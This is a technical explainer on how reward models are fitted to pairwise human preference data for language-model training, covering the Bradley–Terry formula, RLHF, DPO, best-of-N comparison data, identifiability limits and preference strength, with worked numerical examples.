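# Learning rewards from pairwise human comparisons: what preference data implies and how far it can be relied on

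## Comparisons instead of scores

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices they make between options. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use one form of it. They show a person a prompt and two responses, record which response the person prefers, and repeat this thousands of times. They then use these records, and an assumption about how people choose, to infer a reward, which is a function that gives every response a number, higher for the responses people are more likely to choose. The developers train a model towards high rewards, or use the rewards to pick among finished responses. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

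Each record in preference data is a comparison, and the person who makes the choice is called an annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two real comparisons from a study in which 87 people judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In one, the participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Response A explained when each plan makes sense, with about three hours of film as the dividing line, and asked for the titles. Response B came from the same language model, but with access to stored notes about the participant, one of which mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy. It recommended one film a night over three evenings. The participant marked "B slightly better" on a five-point scale and left the explanation field blank.

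Another participant had to finish a presentation that day. Both responses proposed two blocks of focused work, but the one written with stored notes put the first block at noon, the person's most productive time according to the notes. The participant judged the plan written without notes "much better", again without giving a reason. Perhaps that plan was fuller or noon had already passed, but the record contains only the texts and the choice.

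Some projects ask for scores instead. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset analysed in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between two ratings served as the preference. Ratings require each annotator to apply the scale consistently across hundreds of prompts and different annotators to mean the same thing by a 4, whereas choosing between two responses requires neither. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found comparisons easier for people in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they wanted.

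Writing the reward by hand is harder still. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its designer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Demonstrations are another option, but they require someone who can do the task. Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

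A bare choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so accurately estimating a reward takes many comparisons. The choice is also relative, so one response is recorded as preferred even when both are wrong, as Lambert points out.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It is an assumption about how choices arise: every response has a score, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt x and a scoring function r,

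P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by 1, annotators should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88% of the time. Each further point multiplies the odds in A's favour by e, about 2.72.

A reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons to produce these scores. It takes in a prompt and one response and outputs one number. For each record, the training program runs the network on both responses and computes a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the choice:

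loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that A wins | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The program then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the dataset. The push on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. It is 0.5 when the scores were level, 0.12 when the winner already led by 2, and 0.88 when the winner trailed by 2. So the records that contradict the current scores move the network most, whether the annotator was perceptive or careless.

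Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. The total loss on those records is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B, because the formula then gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Real datasets rarely have so many votes on one pair. MultiPref, the other dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, which is more than usual. The network therefore has to estimate most score gaps from what it has learned on other pairs. The formula uses only these gaps, so the scores have no natural zero. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit their preferences.

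### From tournaments to assistants

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a way of placing items on a scale from judgements about pairs of them, using a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. Two years later Ernst Zermelo developed the logistic version to estimate the strengths of tournament players. In his version, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and the score in the modern formula is the logarithm of a player's strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Zermelo with introducing the model and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with formalizing it in 1952. The model spread to psychometrics, the study of voting, and sports statistics. The Elo system used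 in chess is closely related and predicts who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

In all these settings, each player or item on a fixed list gets its own score. A language model's responses form no such list, since almost every response is new. A learned function can instead compute the score from the content, so that it also applies to things no annotator has compared. Christiano and colleagues trained a deep neural network to do this in 2017, though for simulated robots and Atari games, not for text. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward network learned from their answers while the agent continued to act, learn from the predicted reward and produce new clips for comparison. The researchers used 700 human comparisons for each of eight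 robotics tasks. With about an hour of human time, they also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward.

Other researchers applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and to summarize. In 2022 two companies described general assistants built with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's work. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards higher scores from the reward model.

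The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of them had also supplied training data, but in a preliminary check, contractors who had not supplied any showed about the same preference. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general.

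*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations and choose between two responses at every turn. Workers who wanted help with a task picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so that the researchers could train against it. Reward models trained mainly for helpfulness or mainly for harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality, while models trained on a mixture could judge both. So what a reward model learns depends heavily on the question the annotators were answering.

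### Three uses of the comparisons

Reward models are most often used to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model.

Researchers usually measure that movement with the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the old model gave each 50% while the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log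 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models in this example gives about 0.51.

Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Bai and colleagues used this technique, which they called rejection sampling, when gathering one of their three batches of comparisons. Any model trained on comparisons and used to pick one response from several is a selector, usually a reward model.

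Developers can also train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the winners relative to the losers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but computes the scores from the language model's own probabilities. A language model trained this way can therefore also rank candidate responses and serve as a selector.

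DPO gave the word "implicit" a second meaning. The implied reward is the scoring function that someone infers from a set of comparisons rather than specifies. The policy's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a reference model, usually the one from which training started. With a constant of 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as probable has an implicit reward of about 0.30, and one that has become half as probable has about −0.07. Anyone can compute this number for any two language models, even if neither was trained on human comparisons.

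Pukdee and colleagues describe a case in which the reward implied by comparisons resembles a policy's implicit reward. If the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources, the comparisons imply a reward equal to the log of the ratio of a response's probability among winners to its probability among losers. The policy's implicit reward is also a log ratio, but it describes a model rather than a dataset, so the two rewards agree only to the extent that training has made them agree.

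### Where people still compare

Developers now have several substitutes for the annotator. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program with tests, a rule can supply the reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that preferences are for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. Checks can also produce comparisons without an annotator. For example, a developer can prompt a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, prompt it again without that condition, and record the first poem as the winner.

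For the rest, an AI judge is a cheap alternative to human labellers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model to score responses for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, so that it could compare ways of choosing pairs at scale. Its stated goal was not to replace human judgement fully. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, lists both human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets as standard material.

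The case for continuing to pay human annotators is strongest where the judgement takes expertise or depends on the person asking. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. They required degrees for science questions and work experience for programming questions, and they forbade annotators to use language models. They also noted that, as of May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models, which is indirect evidence that human labels are still worth paying for.

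*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a more direct test. Given the same queries, responses and stored notes, GPT-5.2 predicted the participants' clear preferences a little under 60% of the time. Always guessing the more common choice would have been right 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose the response written with stored notes in 67% of cases, while the participants chose it in 45%. The test covered 291 pairs and only one judge model, so a stronger judge might do better. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, which no outside judge, human or artificial, can do.

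Researchers often use written rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria, alongside human choices. In the same study, a language model proposed criteria that might explain some of the participants' choices, and the researchers fitted a weight for each criterion to the choices. The weighted rubric correctly predicted 73% of the preferences of people whose choices were not used in the fitting. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained on rewards specified separately for each prompt and used human comparisons as a final check. Three non-expert annotators compared 150 pairs of responses from before and after training without knowing which was which.

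Arena, a public site where users compare the responses of two models, uses their votes to rank the models. According to Lambert, it reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies. Lambert also says the balance between human and AI preference data in training the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he knew of no open model released with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

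## The reward a set of comparisons implies

Even without an assumed formula, a large set of comparisons determines one number for each pair of responses that annotators compared, which is the share of records in which A won. In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 annotators chose A, that number is 73%. Pukdee and colleagues call the collection of these numbers the conditional preference distribution and treat it as the preference information in the data. It contains no scores and no entries for pairs that nobody compared.

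The same 73% can arise in different ways. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley–Terry formula from annotators who each have a personal bias for or against every response and always choose accordingly, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. Sun, Shen and Ton add that randomness in the individual judgement leads to the same formula. If each annotator sees a pair only once, annotators who disagree with each other can therefore produce the same data as annotators who are each unsure.

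Pukdee and colleagues ask when a set of scores exists that matches the comparison data, and what training produces when none does. Statisticians usually start by assuming a set of scores and ask how well it can be recovered from the data.

### When a Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fits if and only if every response can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B (the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses) equal h(A)/h(B). The score of a response is then the logarithm of its h.

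Odds therefore multiply along a chain. A 73% chance of winning means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If A beats B at those odds, and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is an 88% chance. With any other figure, no set of scores fits all three probabilities exactly. The constraint tightens quickly as responses are added. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine independent gaps, according to the survey by Fang and colleagues. Nine of the probabilities can set those gaps, and the other 36 must then match them for the fit to be exact.

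One way of building a dataset guarantees that they do. Suppose a developer draws every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, and ignores the winner when drawing the loser. For one prompt, the models produce three responses with these frequencies:

| Response | Share of winners | Share of losers | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | log 3 = 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | log 1 = 0 |
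| C | 10% | 50% | log 0.2 = −1.61 |

A record with A as winner and B as loser turns up with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse record with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So A wins 75% of the records that compare the two, which is just what the logistic formula gives for a gap of 1.10. The other two pairs work out as well. Writing p₊ for the distribution of winners and p₋ for the distribution of losers, the odds are

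[ p₊(A) · p₋(B) ] / [ p₊(B) · p₋(A) ] = [ p₊(A) / p₋(A) ] / [ p₊(B) / p₋(B) ].

The right-hand side has one factor that depends only on A and one that depends only on B, as the condition requires. The implied reward is therefore the log ratio mentioned earlier, log( p₊ / p₋ ), up to a constant.

No one judged the responses in this example, so the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. If the strong model writes longer answers, length will raise the score, whether or not anyone likes long answers.

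Independent winners and losers are enough for an exact fit, but they aren't necessary. If an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs from a single model, the fit is exact by assumption, but the winner and loser are not independent, because a poor winner suggests an even poorer loser. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that for any probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry reward, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same probabilities.

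Pairs made by editing are much further from independent. A person or a model takes a response, repairs it, and records the repaired version as the winner, so the loser very nearly determines the winner. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data. The model could fail, for instance, if editors add an example to a bare answer, add a caveat to an answer with an example, and cut an answer with both back to the bare one because it has become too long. Each editor sees the edit as an improvement, but the recorded preferences form a loop, which no scores can fit. Edits that only remove factual errors would be much less troublesome, since every edit reduces the number of errors and the preferences therefore can't form a loop. Pukdee and colleagues concede that independence is difficult to test with text, so in practice a developer has to ask how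 the pairs were made.

### The closest fit

Training goes ahead whether or not an exact fit exists. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant and a fixed scale factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is equal to

the sum over compared pairs of (share of all records that compare this pair) × KL(actual probability of a win, predicted probability of a win).

The KL divergence here measures how far the model's predicted preference probabilities for a pair are from the annotators' actual ones. If some Bradley–Terry reward matches these probabilities exactly, the sum can reach zero, and training with enough data and a flexible enough network recovers the probability for every compared pair. Otherwise, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average, with more weight on the pairs that annotators saw more often.

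Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already written the loss in this form, but they started by assuming that the annotator has an implicit distribution p over responses and prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). If this holds and every pair has some chance of being compared, the fitted reward is the logarithm of p plus a constant. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would correspond to an annotator whose implicit distribution gives the three responses 67%, 24% and 9%. They tested this with 32,768 simulated comparisons of points on a line, and a small network recovered the two-humped distribution that had generated the choices. Their result matches the log ratio above if the losing responses are spread evenly over all responses, because p₋ is then constant.

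Now suppose that no set of rewards fits the choices exactly. Annotators compare three responses, each pair equally often. They prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time, where an exact fit would need 88%.

At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss, which Pukdee and colleagues work out, to zero. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 133 times (73 against B and 60 against C), B wins 100 times (27 against A and 73 against C), and C wins 67 times (40 against A and 27 against B). Scores of about 0.46 for A, 0 for B and −0.46 for C reproduce these totals.

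| Pair | Wins in the data | Wins the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% | 61% |
| B against C | 73% | 61% |
| A against C | 60% | 72% |

The fit gets the order right, but every probability it predicts is off by about 12 percentage points. It also predicts the most lopsided preference for the pair that was most evenly split in the data.

The errors form a loop. Compared with the fit, the data contain equal numbers of extra wins for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding such a loop to the data doesn't change any response's total wins, so it doesn't change the fit, however large the loop is. For example, if A beat B 86% of the time, B beat C 86% of the time, and A beat C only 47% of the time, the fitted scores would still put A ahead of C by 0.93, even though most annotators would prefer C to A.

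In the extreme case the loop is all there is. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for each pair. Data from annotators who toss a coin would imply the same reward. (Such cycles can arise from pooling people who each have a perfectly consistent order, a subject for a later section.)

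How often annotators see each pair also affects the fit. If they had compared A with C ten times as often as the other two pairs, with the same opinions, the fit would predict about 62% for A against C and 56% for each of the other pairs. That is close to the 60% for A against C, but it fits the other two poorly. When the formula holds exactly, this weighting makes no difference, because one set of scores fits every pair.

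Pukdee and colleagues checked the account by simulation. They generated choices that fit a known reward, made a second version of the data by adding loops, and trained a reward model on each. With 131,072 records, the scores were about equally close to the known reward, with a typical error of 0.10 on the original data and 0.07 on the altered data. But the predicted probabilities were less accurate on the altered data, where they were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on the original. Much of the 6.6-point error would remain however many records one added, and a developer who looked only at the scores would have no reason to suspect it.

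### What the comparisons leave open

Even if a reward fits the comparisons perfectly, others fit equally well. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a prompt's scores changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition about the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The data therefore do not determine how a 3 on one prompt compares with a 1 on another. This does no harm when choosing among responses to the same prompt, but it can when someone sets a single cut-off for all prompts or reads a low average score as evidence that a prompt is hard.

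Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Annotators rarely make such comparisons, but Sun and colleagues argue for them and found no inherent advantage in comparing responses to the same prompt. Annotators would sometimes face odd questions, such as whether a recipe is a better answer to its prompt than a proof is to another.

Within a prompt, comparisons determine the difference between two responses' scores only if a chain of comparisons links them. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and C with D. Raising the scores of C and D by the same amount then leaves the predictions for both pairs unchanged. Fang and colleagues give a general rule for models in which each item has its own score. The comparisons determine the scores if they connect all the items and a further condition, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, fixes the constant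 that can be added to every score.

Preference datasets for language models have far fewer comparisons than this. Sun and colleagues point out that a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with the ranking of whole chatbots on Arena, where 1.7 million votes covered 130 models and each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In theory, estimating N separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. With too few comparisons to do this for individual responses, the network has to rely on giving similar scores to responses with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their content. How a response to one prompt ranks against the thousands of responses it was never compared with is extrapolated from these similarities.

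If a response appears in only one comparison and wins it, raising its score always lowers the loss on that comparison, so no finite score fits best. Fang and colleagues cite L. R. Ford's 1957 proof that, when each item has its own score, a finite best fit exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. A pair with a single vote fails this test. The gaps between a trained reward model's scores are finite because its network is limited, because a penalty holds large scores down, or because training stopped.

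Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to decide which ambiguities matter. They group all rewards that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts. More data can identify the right group, but not the right reward within it. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward in the group leads to the same result, such as the same best policy. If some lead to different results, no amount of the same kind of data is enough for that use. By this test, the constant for each prompt doesn't matter when the reward is used to pick a response, but it does when the reward is compared with a cut-off.

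Their theorems concern agents that act over many steps, like the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues. Such an agent collects a reward at each step, and annotators compare stretches of its behaviour. Suppose a robot has to cross a hallway, and one adds 2 points for entering the hallway and subtracts 2 for leaving it. (If later rewards count for less, the amounts need a small adjustment.) The total for a complete crossing stays the same, so comparisons between complete runs cannot reveal the change. The best behaviour also stays the same, so the change does no harm as long as the agent stays in this environment. The constant for each prompt is the one-step version of this change. If annotators also compare fragments, including ones that end in the hallway, their comparisons can reveal the change, and under the Bradley–Terry formula unlimited data determine the reward of every step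 that can occur.

In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices can reveal more about the reward than flawless ones. A flawless annotator always picks the better run, which reveals only the order. An annotator whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better run 55% of the time when the gap in reward is small and 95% of the time when it is large, so the frequencies also reveal the size of the gap. Order alone is often not enough to choose a policy when outcomes are uncertain, because the choice depends on whether a sure middling result is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. The result requires the mistakes to follow the formula exactly and every pair to be judged many times, and Skalse and colleagues say that neither holds in practice.

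Ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one setting may matter in another. Comparisons don't constrain the reward at all for steps that never occur in the training environment, and a new environment may make those steps possible. The problem is worse for rewards inferred from an expert's actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the same action has different results in the new environment, the learned reward may take almost any value, even if every demonstration was perfect.

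### Margin and connectivity

A language model's environment does not change in quite this way, but the model may be judged on responses unlike those annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues study this problem for finite datasets. They measure success by how often the learned reward orders two test responses correctly, and derive a lower bound that depends on two properties of the data.

Whether the estimated scores put two items in the right order depends partly on the margin, the true gap between their scores. If the gap is 2, the order is right as long as the estimated gap is off by less than 2. If the gap is 0.1, a small error can reverse the order. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few records, but the advantage shrank as the number of records grew.

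The other property is connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs pin down the gaps between test responses. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the network could learn, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair. Then

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (average of (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs).

A connectivity near zero means that two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs but disagree widely on the test pairs. Suppose annotators only compared short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones. A function that adds 10 points to every long answer would then fit the comparisons as well as one that adds none, and the difference would first show up when a selector chose between a long answer and a short one. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional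 to connectivity.

Very easy and very hard comparisons both reduce connectivity. In the simulations, it was about 4 when the losers came almost evenly from all the items. It fell to about 0.03 when nearly all the losers were the worst items, and to 0.006 when nearly all were among the best. Accuracy was poor at both extremes. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, as expected of a worst-case measure.

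Pukdee and colleagues then tested the idea on four real datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and trained a linear scorer on the embeddings of one fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which an existing reward model had relabelled.

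| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does about four points better than the two datasets that emphasize safety, and its connectivity to the test pairs is several times theirs. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it does best. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that a dataset needs both connectivity and large margins.

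Four datasets are little evidence for a claim about two causes, and the figures don't fit it perfectly. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger margins, but no better accuracy. UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its test pairs were the same kind as its training pairs. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, so UltraFeedback's value of 0.0009 suggests that the absolute figures depend a good deal on the sample and on how the test pairs were chosen. It seems safe to draw the more modest conclusion that training on 10,000 comparisons on the wrong subject can lower accuracy by several points even when the margins look adequate.

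### Recording the best of N as the winner

Developers have some control over margin and connectivity because they choose which responses to compare. A common method is to sample N responses from a model, have a judge pick the best, and record it as the winner over one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the reward these comparisons imply. Best-of-N here is a way to collect comparisons before there is a reward model to select responses.

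The analysis assumes a judge who always picks the response with the highest true reward, and begins with the case in which the loser is a fresh, independent sample from the same model. Winners and losers are then independent, so the implied reward is the log of a response's probability of being the best of N divided by its ordinary probability. Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than the given one. All N samples have to fall within that share for the response to win. If no single response is very common, the implied reward comes to approximately

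(N − 1) × log F + a constant.

With N = 1, the winner is a random sample, and the implied reward is the same for every response. With larger N, the implied reward always ranks responses in the same order as the judge. But the formula doesn't include the judge's scores, only N and where a response ranks among the model's own responses.

If the loser is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the implied reward is approximately (N − 1) × log( F / (1 − F) ), which spreads out rewards at the top of the range much more. The table gives the implied reward gaps between a median response and one at the 90th percentile, and between the 90th and the 99th.

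| N | Loser a random sample: 50th to 90th | Loser a random sample: 90th to 99th | Loser the worst of N: 50th to 90th | Loser the worst of N: 90th to 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 33.0 | 36.0 |

With the same judge, model and prompt, the implied reward can rise by 0.6 or by 33 from a median response to a very good one, depending on how the developer assembled the pairs. If the losing responses are picked at random, the step from very good to excellent looks small, while if each is the worst of N, that step is slightly larger than the one from median to very good. Changing the model also changes the reward, because a response that is average for a weak model may be near the bottom for a strong one.

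In practice the loser usually comes from the same batch as the winner, either picked at random or as the worst of the batch. The winner is then always the better of the two, so a perfect judge never reverses its preference on a pair. The loss therefore keeps falling as the reward gaps widen, so no finite reward minimizes it. If the network can only produce scores within a fixed range, the learned gaps approach those of the independent version as N grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for random losers, and exponentially for worst-of-batch losers. Human judges would sometimes choose the inferior response, which keeps the gaps finite, but the theorem then no longer covers the data.

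Raising N widens the margins proportionally, which makes responses easier to rank, but it also reduces connectivity, potentially exponentially fast. When N is very large and losers are chosen at random, nearly every record compares the single best response with some other response, and middling responses are rarely compared with each other. If the loser is instead the worst of N, nearly every record compares the very best response with the very worst.

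Which effect dominates depends on the number of records. In simulations, larger N gave better accuracy when records were few. From 8,192 records upwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 records it led N = 8 by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Pukdee and colleagues found that larger N again helped when records were few. Its advantage faded as records accumulated, but small N never overtook it. In that experiment, 2,048 records with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 records with N = 2, but the latter required half as many generated responses.

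They therefore advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get. This advice depends on how much work each label takes. They estimate that finding the best of N takes about log₂ N pairwise judgements, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which has N − 1 matches. If annotators can only judge pairs, each record with N = 16 takes 15 judgements, and 2,048 records take over 30,000, compared with 8,192 for the alternative with the same accuracy. A large N saves human effort only where people can pick the best from a group at a glance, which is plausible for pictures and much less so for long answers.

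A developer can make finer adjustments through the choice of model. The implied gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality, so generating more responses of intermediate quality widens that gap. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by making responses in a chosen band of quality more or less frequent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task depends on separating harmful answers from acceptable ones, extra low-scoring responses improved accuracy and extra high-scoring ones reduced it substantially, as the researchers had predicted for such a task.

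The results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. Nearly correct solutions were expected to help, but accuracy rose when the researchers thinned out the responses with medium scores. They point out that the model was already strong on these problems. Its responses clustered around a reward of 25, about the average for correct solutions in the test pairs, while incorrect ones averaged about 15, so a score that was medium for this model was not medium for the test. This explanation may well be right, but it means that a developer needs to know where the important comparisons lie on the model's scale before deciding which responses to add.

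## Strength of preference

In the study of answers to people's own ChatGPT queries, one participant marked a response "slightly better" and another marked one "much better". Most preference datasets would record both simply as wins. A single choice shows which response was preferred but not by how much, yet a reward model trained on such choices predicts a specific gap in reward for every pair.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, size comes from inconsistency: a near-even split means a small gap, and a lopsided one means a large gap. Solving the formula for the gap gives

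r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the share of annotators who choose A. A share of 55% implies a gap of 0.20, 95% implies 2.94, and 99% implies 4.60. Going from 50% to 73% adds one point, and so does going from 95% to 98%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, warn that training on this scale encourages a small increase near 100% as much as a much larger one near 50%, which may be undesirable.

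Large gaps are also harder to measure. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, use a standard measure of statistical information, which equals p(1 − p) for a single comparison. One comparison between equal items gives about as much information as 38 comparisons between items 5 points apart. In 100 comparisons at that distance, the weaker item wins less than once on average. The estimated gap would be 4.6 if it won once, 3.9 if it won twice, and infinite if it never won.

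### When every vote goes the same way

If a pair has only one vote, no finite difference in reward fits it best, and a few more votes don't reliably help. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can look like 100% in a small sample. With three votes, all three will favor the preferred option 51% of the time.

The gap that training produces for such a pair depends on what limits it. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap to the loss on one record, the total is lowest at a gap of about 1.6, and the model predicts that 84% of annotators would make the same choice. With a penalty a tenth as large, the gap is about 3.4 and the prediction is 97%. The annotator's vote is the same in both cases, so the difference in strength comes entirely from the penalty.

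A network shares its weights across all pairs, so it can't set each score gap separately, but the same problem can arise for a whole dataset. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects it to complete separation, where some set of scores predicts every recorded result correctly. Each time those scores are doubled, the loss falls further. This applies to a large network that has memorized its training records.

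Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the gap between scores. One is to cap the scores, but Bong and Rinaldo object that the developer then has to know the true range in advance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty that grows as a predicted preference approaches 100%, so that the loss is lowest at a finite gap. The usual loss treats each recorded choice as a preference of 100%, but *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) sets a lower target for marginal preferences. If the target is 73%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. This method requires an estimate of how marginal each preference was, which could come from an annotator using a finer scale or a language model giving scores.

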